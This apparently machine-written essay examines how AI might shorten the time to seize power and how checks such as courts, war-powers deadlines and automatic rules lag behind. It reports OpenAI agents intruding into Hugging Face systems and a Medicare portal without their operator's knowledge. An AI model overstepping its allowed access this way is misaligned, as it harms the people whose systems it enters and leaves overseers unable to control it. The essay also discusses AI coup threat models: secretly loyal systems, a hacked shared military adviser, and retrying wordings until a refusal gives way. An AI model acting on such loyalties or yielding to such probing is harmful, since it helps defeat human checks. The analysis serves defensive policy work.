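Tunisia's parliament had a guarantee much like Article 16 in 2021, but the guards did not obey it. The War Powers time limit is even weaker because it depends on the president for both steps.

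### The 60-day clock

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends American forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) stresses that the deadline applies even if Congress does nothing.

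The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock expired on 1 May, according to CBS News. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a hearing that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock. OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress deferred to Trump. On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April.

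The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April a destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship and disabled it. The administration could say that hostilities were over partly because the act does not define the term. In 1973 a House committee said it covers a confrontation in which no shots have been fired, but since 1975 the executive branch has usually taken it to mean an exchange of fire. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because a computer can read prices, but a person has to judge whether hostilities exist.

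Another automatic rule did take effect. In June, government watchdogs began a legally required review, acknowledging that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*). Administration officials were still maintaining that hostilities had ended. The watchdogs had less at stake than the president and could begin a review on their own.

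Later that month, both houses of Congress directed the president to withdraw. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) describes this as a first since the act passed in 1973. Congress used a concurrent resolution, the simple-majority method that *Chadha* probably invalidated. Trump ignored it, according to *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* (Murray).

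American strikes resumed on 7 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* reports that Trump sent a new notice, and that his administration believed it opened a second 60-day window. In effect, the limit on unauthorized war had become closer to a permission that the president could renew. The second window should have closed in early September, but the campaign was still under way later that month. On 24 September, the Senate rejected another resolution against it by 49 votes to 50.

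An Iranian-American group sued the same day. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that the group asked the court to declare the war unlawful, not to order it stopped. Courts have often dismissed such cases because the plaintiffs lacked standing or the dispute seemed to belong to the elected branches. On 19 November, after an election in which Republicans lost heavily, the Senate rejected another resolution, 48–51. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September measure, told CBS News that a resolution that never goes to the president is "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

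Presidents of both parties have found ways around the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities. Ronald Reagan treated each clash with Iran in 1987–88 as a separate incident with its own 60 days, a method Just Security calls "salami-slicing". Barack Obama argued in 2011 that American airstrikes in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, which it said came largely from drones. An automatic limit works well when officials willingly apply it to themselves, but presidents have a strong interest in reading "hostilities" narrowly.

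Just Security recommends defining the word, shortening the deadline and automatically cutting off funds when it passes. The cutoff is probably the most valuable of these because it would prevent the president from continuing without new money from Congress, whereas a deadline only requires him to stop. Under current Senate rules, 41 senators can block a bill to pay for a war, but it takes 67 to override his veto of a bill to end it. Murray reports that Democrats were already considering how to use the 11 December funding deadline against the Iran war.

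Even a lapse in funding stops spending only if someone in the Treasury or the Pentagon declines to pay. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the administration paid soldiers out of unspent research money.

### Disqualification in Colorado

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the American Civil War, bars from office anyone who swore as an official to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can lift the bar. The section does not mention a trial or vote before the bar applies, and several scholars argued after 6 January 2021 that it already applied to Trump.

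In December 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled by 4 votes to 3 that section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment disqualified Donald Trump from the presidency, and ordered the state to keep him off its presidential primary ballot. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Trump v. Anderson* on 4 March 2024, a day before the primary. All nine justices held that a state cannot enforce section 3 against a presidential candidate. Five also said that enforcing it against federal officeholders requires legislation from Congress. The Court did not decide whether Trump had taken part in an insurrection.

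The justices' main reason was that if each state decided for itself, a candidate might be on the ballot in one state and off it in the next on the same facts, a serious problem in a national election. But the five-justice ruling is hard to reconcile with the text, as three of the other justices pointed out. Congress needs a two-thirds vote to lift the bar, yet under the ruling a simple majority can keep it from applying by never passing a law to enforce it.

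The Constitution also requires a president to be at least 35, and nobody thinks this rule needs a statute to take effect. But anyone can check a birth certificate, while deciding whether someone took part in an insurrection takes evidence and judgment. Section 3 did work where a court could make that judgment. In September 2022, a New Mexico judge removed Couy Griffin, a county commissioner who had joined the crowd at the Capitol. *Anderson* left states free to disqualify people from state office.

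### Article 239 of Honduras's constitution

Honduras had an automatic disqualification with a much broader trigger. Article 239 of its 1982 constitution barred former presidents from holding the office again. An official who broke this rule or proposed changing it, and anyone who supported him directly or indirectly, would "immediately" lose their posts and be ineligible for any other for ten years.

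President Manuel Zelaya planned a nonbinding poll for 28 June 2009, the day soldiers removed him. It was to ask whether Hondurans wanted to vote that November on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Defenders of his removal later argued that he had in effect proposed ending the ban on re-election, so he had already lost office under Article 239 and the soldiers had merely detained a former president.

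This argument has several problems. No court had found that Zelaya had proposed changing the rule. The poll question did not mention re-election, and voters were due to choose his successor in the same November election, so the poll could hardly have kept him in office. The Supreme Court had ordered his arrest, but the constitution forbade exiling a citizen. Congress also voted to remove him later that day, which would have been unnecessary if he had already lost office. A Honduran truth commission concluded in 2011 that the removal was a coup.

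In April 2015, Honduras's Supreme Court set aside the ban on re-election at the request of politicians, including members of the governing party. Under a literal reading of Article 239, the legislators among them had just lost their seats. Nobody enforced that reading, and in practice the article had applied only when people with military backing wanted it to. President Juan Orlando Hernández, from the same party, won a second term in 2017.

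### False triggers and delay

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment did not stop a candidate whom Colorado's highest court had found disqualified, and Manuel Zelaya's opponents used Article 239 of the Honduran constitution to justify the coup against him. Congress could make section 3 easier to apply by letting any state official invoke it, but a partisan official could then use it as Zelaya's opponents used Article 239.

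Whether a lawsuit should automatically suspend a decision depends on how much harm comes from letting unlawful decisions take effect and how much comes from delaying lawful ones. Suppose an agency makes 40 unlawful decisions a year, and each does 10 units of harm if it takes effect while a court considers it. Without automatic suspension, the harm is 400. With it, those 40 decisions do no harm, but people can now delay any decision by suing, so 160 people sue over lawful ones. The automatic rule is better if each of those delays does 2 units of harm, for a total of 320, but worse if each does 3, for a total of 480.

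Germany limits this problem by letting an authority order immediate enforcement and a court review that order quickly. A false trigger there usually causes a delay of weeks or months. Article 239, by contrast, imposed immediate removal and a ten-year ban for something as vague as indirectly supporting a proposal. Automatic safeguards are safer when severe penalties depend on a date or something equally hard to dispute, and when disputable triggers only preserve the existing situation.

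The statistical evidence gives some reason to worry about powers that are easy to trigger. In their 2022 article *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt compared emergency constitutions across countries. Where a constitution gave the executive more advantages during an emergency, more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result about deaths, which they think is most likely because governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

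That result may have other causes. For example, countries where presidents already dominate may both write constitutions that favor the president and have worse rescue services. Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings concern how much power an emergency brings and how easily it starts. They support Ackerman's complaint that emergency regimes give executives too much freedom, but they do not show that the rising majorities he proposes would work.

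A modest rule might be enough to protect the audit office. Its statute could bar anyone from removing files or dismissing auditors for 30 days after an order to close the office. This would delay a lawful closure by a month. If the closure was unlawful, even the slower court could block it with 18 days to spare, provided that the people told to remove the files knew about the rule and followed it.

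## How far AI has already shortened the time to act

AI has already helped officials cancel grants and contracts faster than courts could respond, though skipping the normal review probably saved more time than AI did. None of the documented cases was a power grab. In the American government cases, people gave the orders and set the pace. On 26 February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office he had created in January.

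### Three weeks at the humanities endowment

In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In the resulting lawsuit, Judge McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what happened (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The agency's staff had already rated its recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. They took over the staff's list and looked for more grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, short descriptions from a spreadsheet of about 1,160 rows. For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and limited the answer to 120 characters.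 He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature on the notices and sent them from addresses outside the agency. They listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40.

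| Date | Event | Time since 12 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | DOGE officials first meet the agency's leaders | – |
| 1–3 April | DOGE sends the termination notices | 20–22 days |
| 1 May | Scholarly associations sue | 50 days |
| Late July | McMahon issues a preliminary injunction | About 19 weeks |
| 18 December | McMahon orders the government to complete its record | 281 days |
| May 2026 | McMahon rules the terminations unlawful | About 14 months |

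ChatGPT probably saved DOGE only a few days. At two minutes each, one person could have labeled 1,160 short descriptions in about 39 hours, or a working week. DOGE saved far more time by not reading the applications. If a proper review took half a day per grant, ten staff would have needed about 15 weeks for 1,477 grants, nearly as long as the time between the notices and the injunction.

The labels also had little effect on which grants survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and DOGE canceled grants because the previous administration had awarded them, even when nobody had marked them as DEI. Since officials meant to cancel about 97% of the list, they had little need for a machine to sort it. ChatGPT may have helped mainly by letting them produce hundreds of individual reasons with little effort, which made a mass cancellation look more like a review.

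Similar grant cancellations did not need AI. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, lawyers for the University of California said that the humanities endowment and the National Science Foundation had searched grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". Termination letters began arriving in April 2025, the same month as DOGE's notices. Judge Rita Lin ordered the agencies to restore the grants in June, a month before McMahon's injunction, and the Supreme Court let her order stand in November 2026.

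### What the court learned late

In July 2025 McMahon thought that the humanities terminations probably violated the First Amendment. But she did not yet think the plaintiffs had shown that DOGE acted without legal authority, because she had seen little evidence of what it had done. The government first gave her 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After her December order it produced about 3,700 more. According to ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, the court made some of this material public on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the terminations.

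The government could also have withheld the emails of human reviewers, so using AI did not cause this delay. But automating a step may leave fewer witnesses. Twenty scholars on a panel would have known what they had been asked to do, whereas even the acting chairman did not know ChatGPT had been used.

The government also blamed ChatGPT for any discrimination in the labels. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". If she had accepted the argument, officials could have escaped constitutional limits by delegating the choice to software.

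In one respect, automation made the court's work easier. The government opposed a class action, arguing that each grant needed its own inquiry. McMahon disagreed because DOGE had run all the grants through the same process within a few weeks, so a single ruling could cover everyone. If different officials had each weighed a few dozen applications, she might have had to examine their decisions separately.

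Enforcement still lagged. *Authors Guild members victorious in New York court bout over humanities grants* (So, 2025) reported that the July injunction halted the terminations and kept the agency from committing the money elsewhere. But the injunction did not require immediate payment, and the Authors Guild, another plaintiff, told its members that the agency would release no more funds during the lawsuit. McMahon found in May 2026 that the terminations were still in effect.

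### Ninety thousand contracts

AI made a larger difference at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined DOGE's work there on 17 March 2025, 11 days before the 30-day deadline. ProPublica reports that he thought nobody could review the department's 90,000 contracts by hand in time. He used AI to help write a screening tool and finished a first version on his second day, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

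Lavingia instructed an AI model to mark a contract as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless it directly supported patient care. ProPublica, which obtained the code, points out that neither he nor the model had enough knowledge of the department to judge that. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It sometimes grossly inflated their value, and some were directly tied to patients. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes.

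At ten minutes per contract, reading all 90,000 would take 15,000 hours, or a month's work for about 94 people. Checking only the 2,000 the tool flagged would take about 333 hours, or a month's work for two. The department's press secretary praised DOGE's vetting. By GIJN's count, the department had canceled some 600 contracts. Even if all 600 came from the tool's list, people had dropped or not yet acted on about 70% of its suggestions. They therefore seem to have filtered its output more than Fox and Cavanaugh filtered theirs, though the totals do not show how carefully anyone checked the 600.

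Outside checks came after the cancellations had begun. The department had not disclosed the tool's role. By the time ProPublica revealed it, Lavingia had left DOGE after nearly two months there. Senators then asked a federal watchdog to investigate. Three lawmakers told ProPublica that the administration was still stonewalling their requests for details.

### Visas and a database

The evidence that AI sped up visa revocations is weaker. On 6 March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas, under a program called "Catch and Revoke" (summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project). The government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under that policy in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*.

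But the lawsuits say officials compared visa holders' names with the National Crime Information Center, a police database, which needs no AI. The physics organization AIP reports that the State Department revoked more than 100,000 visas in 2025, including 8,000 student visas, and attributed most of the student cases to encounters with the police. AIP could not establish whether officials were still relying on simple database matches. The 8,000 therefore can't be counted as decisions that AI made, and the number that AI influenced is unknown.

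The courts have responded slowly and have not agreed. In April 2025, a group of university leaders sued over the visa revocations and the termination of students' records in a separate federal database (The PIE News, *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations*, 2026). Officials reactivated records, and the government later argued that the case was moot. On 20 March 2026, eleven months after the suit was filed, Judge Patti Saris rejected that argument and held that courts could review the government's actions, which only allowed the lawsuit to continue (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*, 2026).

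Five months later, another federal court dismissed a similar challenge by two Canadian investors. It ruled on 26 August that a statute bars courts from reviewing visa revocations except in deportation proceedings, according to LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026). If higher courts adopt that view, a person whose visa is revoked while she is abroad may never get a hearing, no matter how officials selected her, and the reaction lag would then be indefinite.

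### Two incidents at OpenAI

In the grant and contract cases, a person approved each cancellation. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal on their own) took actions that the company running them learned about only afterward.

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, and then moved to contain them. Outside investigators, including the nonprofit METR, published their reports on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began.

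The gap was longer in Australia. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It therefore took OpenAI at least 44 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to inform the government.

That second delay depended on how quickly people investigated, consulted their lawyers and decided to notify a government once OpenAI knew. Neither delay depended much on how long the agents took to act, just as Washington's 76-day delay over Niger had little to do with how fast the soldiers moved. Neither incident was an attempt to take political power, but both show that a government may depend on a private company to learn what an AI system has done to it. The company has a reason to check its facts first, and sometimes a reason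 to keep quiet.

### People as the slow step

AI speeds up an act only as far as the people involved allow. Suppose that closing the audit office takes 10 days, with 4 spent on choosing whom to dismiss and writing the letters, and 6 on obtaining signatures and moving files. If software does the first part $s$ times as fast, the closure takes

$$6 + \frac{4}{s} \text{ days}.$$

Doubling the software's speed brings the total to 8 days, which is already enough to beat the faster court. Making the software 100 times as fast brings it to just over 6 days, and faster software can barely reduce it further while people still do the rest. A leader in a hurry therefore soon gains more by cutting the time people take. Fox and Cavanaugh did this at the endowment. Cavanaugh complained that the work had been "dragging out for two or three weeks", and Fox told McDonald that pressure was coming "from the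 top". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House and called the message a tactic.

Faster preparation also gives each reviewer more work. An official who spends 24 minutes on a case can review 20 in an eight-hour day. If software sends her 200 a day, she can let the backlog grow by 180 cases daily or cut her review to 2.4 minutes per case. She may also start approving cases without reading them, which would make her approval a weak check.

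Software companies face the same problem, because programmers usually have a colleague review a change before it goes into a product. A study of AI-written code and human review, published by He and co-authors in July 2026, found that revert rates stayed flat. A revert undoes a change after a team has accepted it, so a rising rate would have suggested that reviewers were letting more bad code through. The finding is some evidence that review can remain effective, but at a flat rate the number of reverts still doubles if programmers accept twice as many changes, and the rate doesn't include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

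Comparing government to code review is probably optimistic. Software teams have automated tests and mostly want to find their own errors, whereas Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the corrections McDonald offered them. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version within minutes, but the scholars who lost their humanities grants in April 2025 were still without them 13 months later.

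## Whether speed alone could outrun every check

Closing the audit office would take at least six days even with faster software, because people still had to sign papers and move files. AI systems might eventually do that work too. If the whole closure took an hour, a court that needed a day to rule could not interrupt it. The same reasoning seems to apply to seizing a whole government, which suggests that a leader with fast enough machines could take power before anyone could respond.

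That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. AI can shorten every necessary step of a power grab, until the whole act takes less time than any check needs to respond.
2. A check that responds too late to block the act cannot reverse it.
3. No check works without human deliberation.

The premise about deliberation matters because a check that worked automatically could act as fast as the attacker. The premises also have to hold for every check, since a leader who acts before the courts can respond still fails if the army refuses to obey him.

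### A compromised adviser

The best material for the argument comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, although speed is only part of their case. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 they wrote that existing AI was too limited to help much with a coup, but that many researchers thought systems with these abilities could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. One system might then do "a month or even a year's worth of thinking" in a day, and a company could run millions of copies. At the higher rate, a single copy would do four years' worth of thinking in the time a court took to reach a ruling in four days.

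Plotters have always been able to take their time planning, so fast thinking helps them mainly when something goes wrong after they act. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured General Akar, but he refused to speak for them, and they didn't broadcast a proclamation without him until more than two and a half hours after his capture.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military relies on AI for strategic advice, and most of its personnel use the same system because it is the best available. A few senior officers who want to overthrow the government hack into it. The system then advises everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and is a fait accompli. The plotters secure key buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously opposes them.

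The coordination game between officers A and B shows why such an adviser could be so effective. Private news that the coup was winning left A's estimate that B would join at 60%, just below the 62.5% at which he would join too. If he knows that nine officers in ten use the same adviser, his estimate becomes

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92,$$

and he joins. A message to each officer in private now has the effect of a public broadcast, and it comes from a source they are used to trusting.

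But officers can also get information from their phones and colleagues, and in Turkey an interview given by smartphone undid much of what the plotters' proclamation had achieved. A military can buy its advice from two companies. If each served half the officers and the plotters had hacked only one, A's estimate would return to 60%. The plotters gain mostly from controlling what everyone hears, and they would still have that advantage if the message took an hour to spread.

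### What stays slow

AI would save time for both sides. The entries below are judgments drawn from past cases, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Check | Attacker's steps that AI shortens | Parts of the lag that AI shortens for the defender | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials | Drafting orders; doing the work of people who refuse | Detecting, naming | Moving troops; choosing whom to obey |
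| Courts | Finishing the act before a hearing; writing justifications | Detecting, naming, some of deciding | Hearing both sides; getting officials to comply |
| Legislatures | Finding legal pretexts | Detecting, naming | Reaching a quorum; winning enough votes |
| Allies | Securing control before they agree on a response | Detecting, naming | Agreeing with one another; sending forces |
| The public | Propaganda and surveillance | Detecting, naming | Gathering in large numbers |
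| Automatic rules | Finding ways around the trigger | All four, if the attacker does not control the software | Compliance, if people have to carry out the rule |

Speed helps an attacker most when the act takes place inside a computer system. Software can revoke 100,000 logins in minutes, and no court can hold a hearing in that time. Speed helps less with physical acts. Better planning might have brought South Korean soldiers into the National Assembly before the vote to lift martial law in December 2024, but it would not have made them willing to drag the members out.

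Forethought accepts that building a military force today is "inherently slow and visible", because it takes many people a long time. It worries that AI could design the weapons, and robots could make them, without any human workers who might reveal the effort. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, however, Davidson says that a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems across its equipment, and that bringing them all under one person's hidden control might be too hard even for a very capable AI, especially if contractors were reviewing the designs.

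Defenders benefit from AI only if they have comparable systems and the authority to act on what they learn. Davidson notes that an opponent's AI could analyze a government's actions and recommend a response, but it could not sign the government's orders or run its robots.

Until machines do most physical work, AI can outpace the checks on some kinds of action but not all. Taking power also requires continued obedience, which nobody can speed up. Whoever has seized an office still needs people to obey him in the weeks and months that follow, and they can change their minds at any point.

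### When a late check can still reverse the act

Checks that came late have often worked. Britain recovered the Falklands after 73 days, and West African troops restored Sierra Leone's president after about ten months. Acting quickly does not in itself make an action harder to undo. Reopening a parliament, for example, takes the same effort whether closing it took a minute or a week.

Speed matters when an act destroys things one after another. Suppose an audit office has 5,000 files and a clerk shreds 500 a day. A court order at the end of the second day saves 4,000. Software could delete all 5,000 in a minute, and the order would save none. If another institution held copies of the files, however, the office would lose nothing at either speed.

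Davidson gives a better reason than speed to fear that late checks will fail, which is that a ruler with capable enough AI might not need the public's cooperation. He mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government, because dissatisfaction had spread through so much of society and they could not run the country well without the cooperation of the people who were dissatisfied.

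Suppose a government falls if less than a share $n$ of its usual work gets done, and AI can take over from strikers a share $a$ of all the work. A strike then brings the government down only if the share of staff who join is more than

$$1 - n + a.$$

With $n = 0.6$ and no AI, a strike succeeds if just over 40% of the staff join. If AI can do 30% of the work, the strikers need just over 70%, and if it can do 60%, even a strike by everyone fails. These thresholds don't depend on how fast the ruler took power. He could replace his officials with AI over ten years and end up just as safe from strikes. If the premise about reversal becomes true, it will probably be because rulers need fewer people, not because they act faster.

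### Speed without the other advantages

Forethought names three ways in which advanced AI would raise the risk of a coup, none of which is speed itself. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that every inspection misses and that the systems later act on. And a few people could have exclusive access to certain capabilities.

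Replacing people with AI removes those who might have refused an order. Secret loyalties hide the plot until it is under way, however long the preparation took. Exclusive access is the advantage most closely tied to speed, because it keeps the checks from getting faster along with the attacker. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

Suppose a president has AI that plans 100 times as fast as his staff but none of these other advantages. He would have better staff work than President Yoon had, but would otherwise be in much the same position. His orders would go out in seconds, but soldiers could refuse them, and his opponents would use equally good AI to work out what he was doing.

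Davidson thinks an army of robots that obey only the president could be enough, even without unusual speed. The president could argue openly that military machines should follow the commander in chief, as drones already do, and that competition with China leaves no time for elaborate safeguards. He would not need to shoot anyone at first. He could ignore one limit on his power after another, and order the robots to clear the streets if people protested. The courts and Congress might have years to object but, as with other salami tactics, would struggle to decide which purchase or order was worth a confrontation. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines.

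Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He explained it partly as two uncertain steps of perhaps 40% each, which multiply to 16%. One was whether a company's leader would be willing to do something egregious, and the other was whether it would work technically. Neither step depends mainly on how fast the act would be.

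Speed alone therefore probably could not outrun every check, but it could make the other three advantages more dangerous. A leader who already has loyal machines could use them before legislators could meet. A later vote would still show which side was lawful, but by then there might be few soldiers or officials left in a position to refuse orders.

### Five seconds in Chicago

Some checks work without deliberation, and financial markets use them routinely. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal market regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

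At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with markets already falling, a large fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of future on the S&P 500 share index. An earlier sale of that size had taken the fund more than five hours. This time it used a program set to sell at 9% of the trading volume regardless of price, and the sale took 20 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contract lost more than 5% of its value in four and a half minutes.

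At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says that market participants used the pause to enter, change and cancel orders. The price reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes, according to a separate account by CME Group. Nobody had to decide at 2:45 to pause trading, because people had already deliberated about when to do so when they wrote the rule.

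The pause may not deserve all the credit, since the price might have recovered anyway and CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard. The company testified that the share market, which had no such mechanism, continued to fall after the futures had stopped. This is useful evidence, though it comes from one afternoon. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that bids and offers remained much thinner after the pause than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

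Automatic pauses also made part of the crisis worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that switched off after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, did not trigger. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. The regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any major share that moved 10% within five minutes.

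The exchange had halted trading for everyone, while the firms' programs halted only their own trading and left the market to whoever remained. The same difference would matter in an automated army. Davidson argues that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A rule requiring honest systems to stop acting would then help the plotter, unless it also stopped the systems loyal to him.

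Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Davidson also proposes pairing systems from different companies, with one controlling a robot and the other able to shut it down. If each system had an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the plotter, the chance that both were would be $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. But these chances would be far from independent if both companies had used the same AI to design their systems.

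### Automatic responses that strike back

The exchange's rule only stopped trading. The market recovered within minutes, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. An automatic rule that answers force with force is much more dangerous, because a missile strike cannot be undone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a possible "flash war", in which automated defenses respond to an error with attacks and counterattacks too quickly for people to intervene.

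If each side's system answers an attack with one that is 20% larger, then after 20 responses the attacks are $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, times their original size. Leaders have almost three weeks to stop this escalation if each response takes a day, but if each takes a second, they have only 20 seconds, which is too short for them to intervene.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which countries defend their borders with millions of drones and program their red lines in advance. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a world war. The scenario is speculative, but it shows how rules that each look reasonable could be disastrous together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in simulated conflicts, military AI systems consistently recommended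 more aggressive action than human strategists did.

People sometimes prevent disasters by refusing to follow a procedure. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A machine programmed to retaliate might have treated the report as real.

Speed can also lead people to escalate deliberately. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a country that fears a quick defeat in a conventional war has a reason to turn to nuclear weapons sooner. But the paper notes that autonomous systems might give countries more time and so make nuclear escalation less likely.

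A rule that automatically sent troops against a suspected coup would be dangerous, because most alarms would be false and two loyal units might each take the other for rebels. Automatic rules are better suited to freezing payments and preserving files. The use of force is better left to people, even though that is slower.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replaced officials, any refusal to carry out an order would have to come from the AI. Forethought therefore recommends training such systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. This could be the fastest check of all, because the systems would already be trained to refuse when the order arrived. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising.

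The refusals would have to be very reliable. If a system rejects an unlawful order 99% of the time, however it is worded, a leader who tries 100 independent wordings has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of getting at least one acceptance. A human official would probably become suspicious long before the hundredth request. Forethought recommends that developers log what people ask of AI systems and review the logs for patterns, so the leader's failed attempts could become evidence against him. It also recommends that the systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

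Identical copies of an AI system create a further weakness, because an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. A thousand soldiers, by contrast, will usually include some who refuse a shocking order.

The law may also be unclear. Suppose AI had been running construction of the White House ballroom in the spring of 2026. A system that judged for itself whether the project was legal might have agreed with Judge Leon and stopped. A system that only checked whether a court order was in force would have kept building, because other judges had suspended his injunction.

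Forethought considers several ways for an AI to handle unclear cases and finds problems with each. An AI that followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those writers hidden power. If it always deferred to a committee or a supreme court, the members of that body could use it to seize power themselves. An AI that interpreted the text alone might act on an unforeseen loophole. In the interview, Davidson suggested having the AI predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. "Good faith" is hard to define, but people already work with such terms, and he expects AI to manage too. Forethought most firmly recommends testing the systems on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

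Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised a different objection, that countries can be too stable. He pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law. Davidson largely agreed, and observed that an automated army would have built-in answers to questions that countries now leave open, such as what soldiers should do if California declared independence. Choosing those answers in advance might be wiser than leaving them to a struggle for power, but bad answers would be harder to change.

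A leader who wants obedient machines may also refuse to buy any other kind, especially during a war. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own. That seems optimistic, because a government can pressure a supplier in many ways. Forethought also argues, more convincingly, that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so safeguards can prevent some attempts even if a determined leader could remove them.

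### Faster checks and built-in delays

AI could shorten the reaction lag as well as the act. With the faster court, the response to the closure of the audit office took 9 days. Suppose software that watches the office's records detects the closure within an hour, and AI helps the lawyers prepare their case in 12 hours. The judge still takes a day, and her order reaches the officials electronically an hour later. The lag is now

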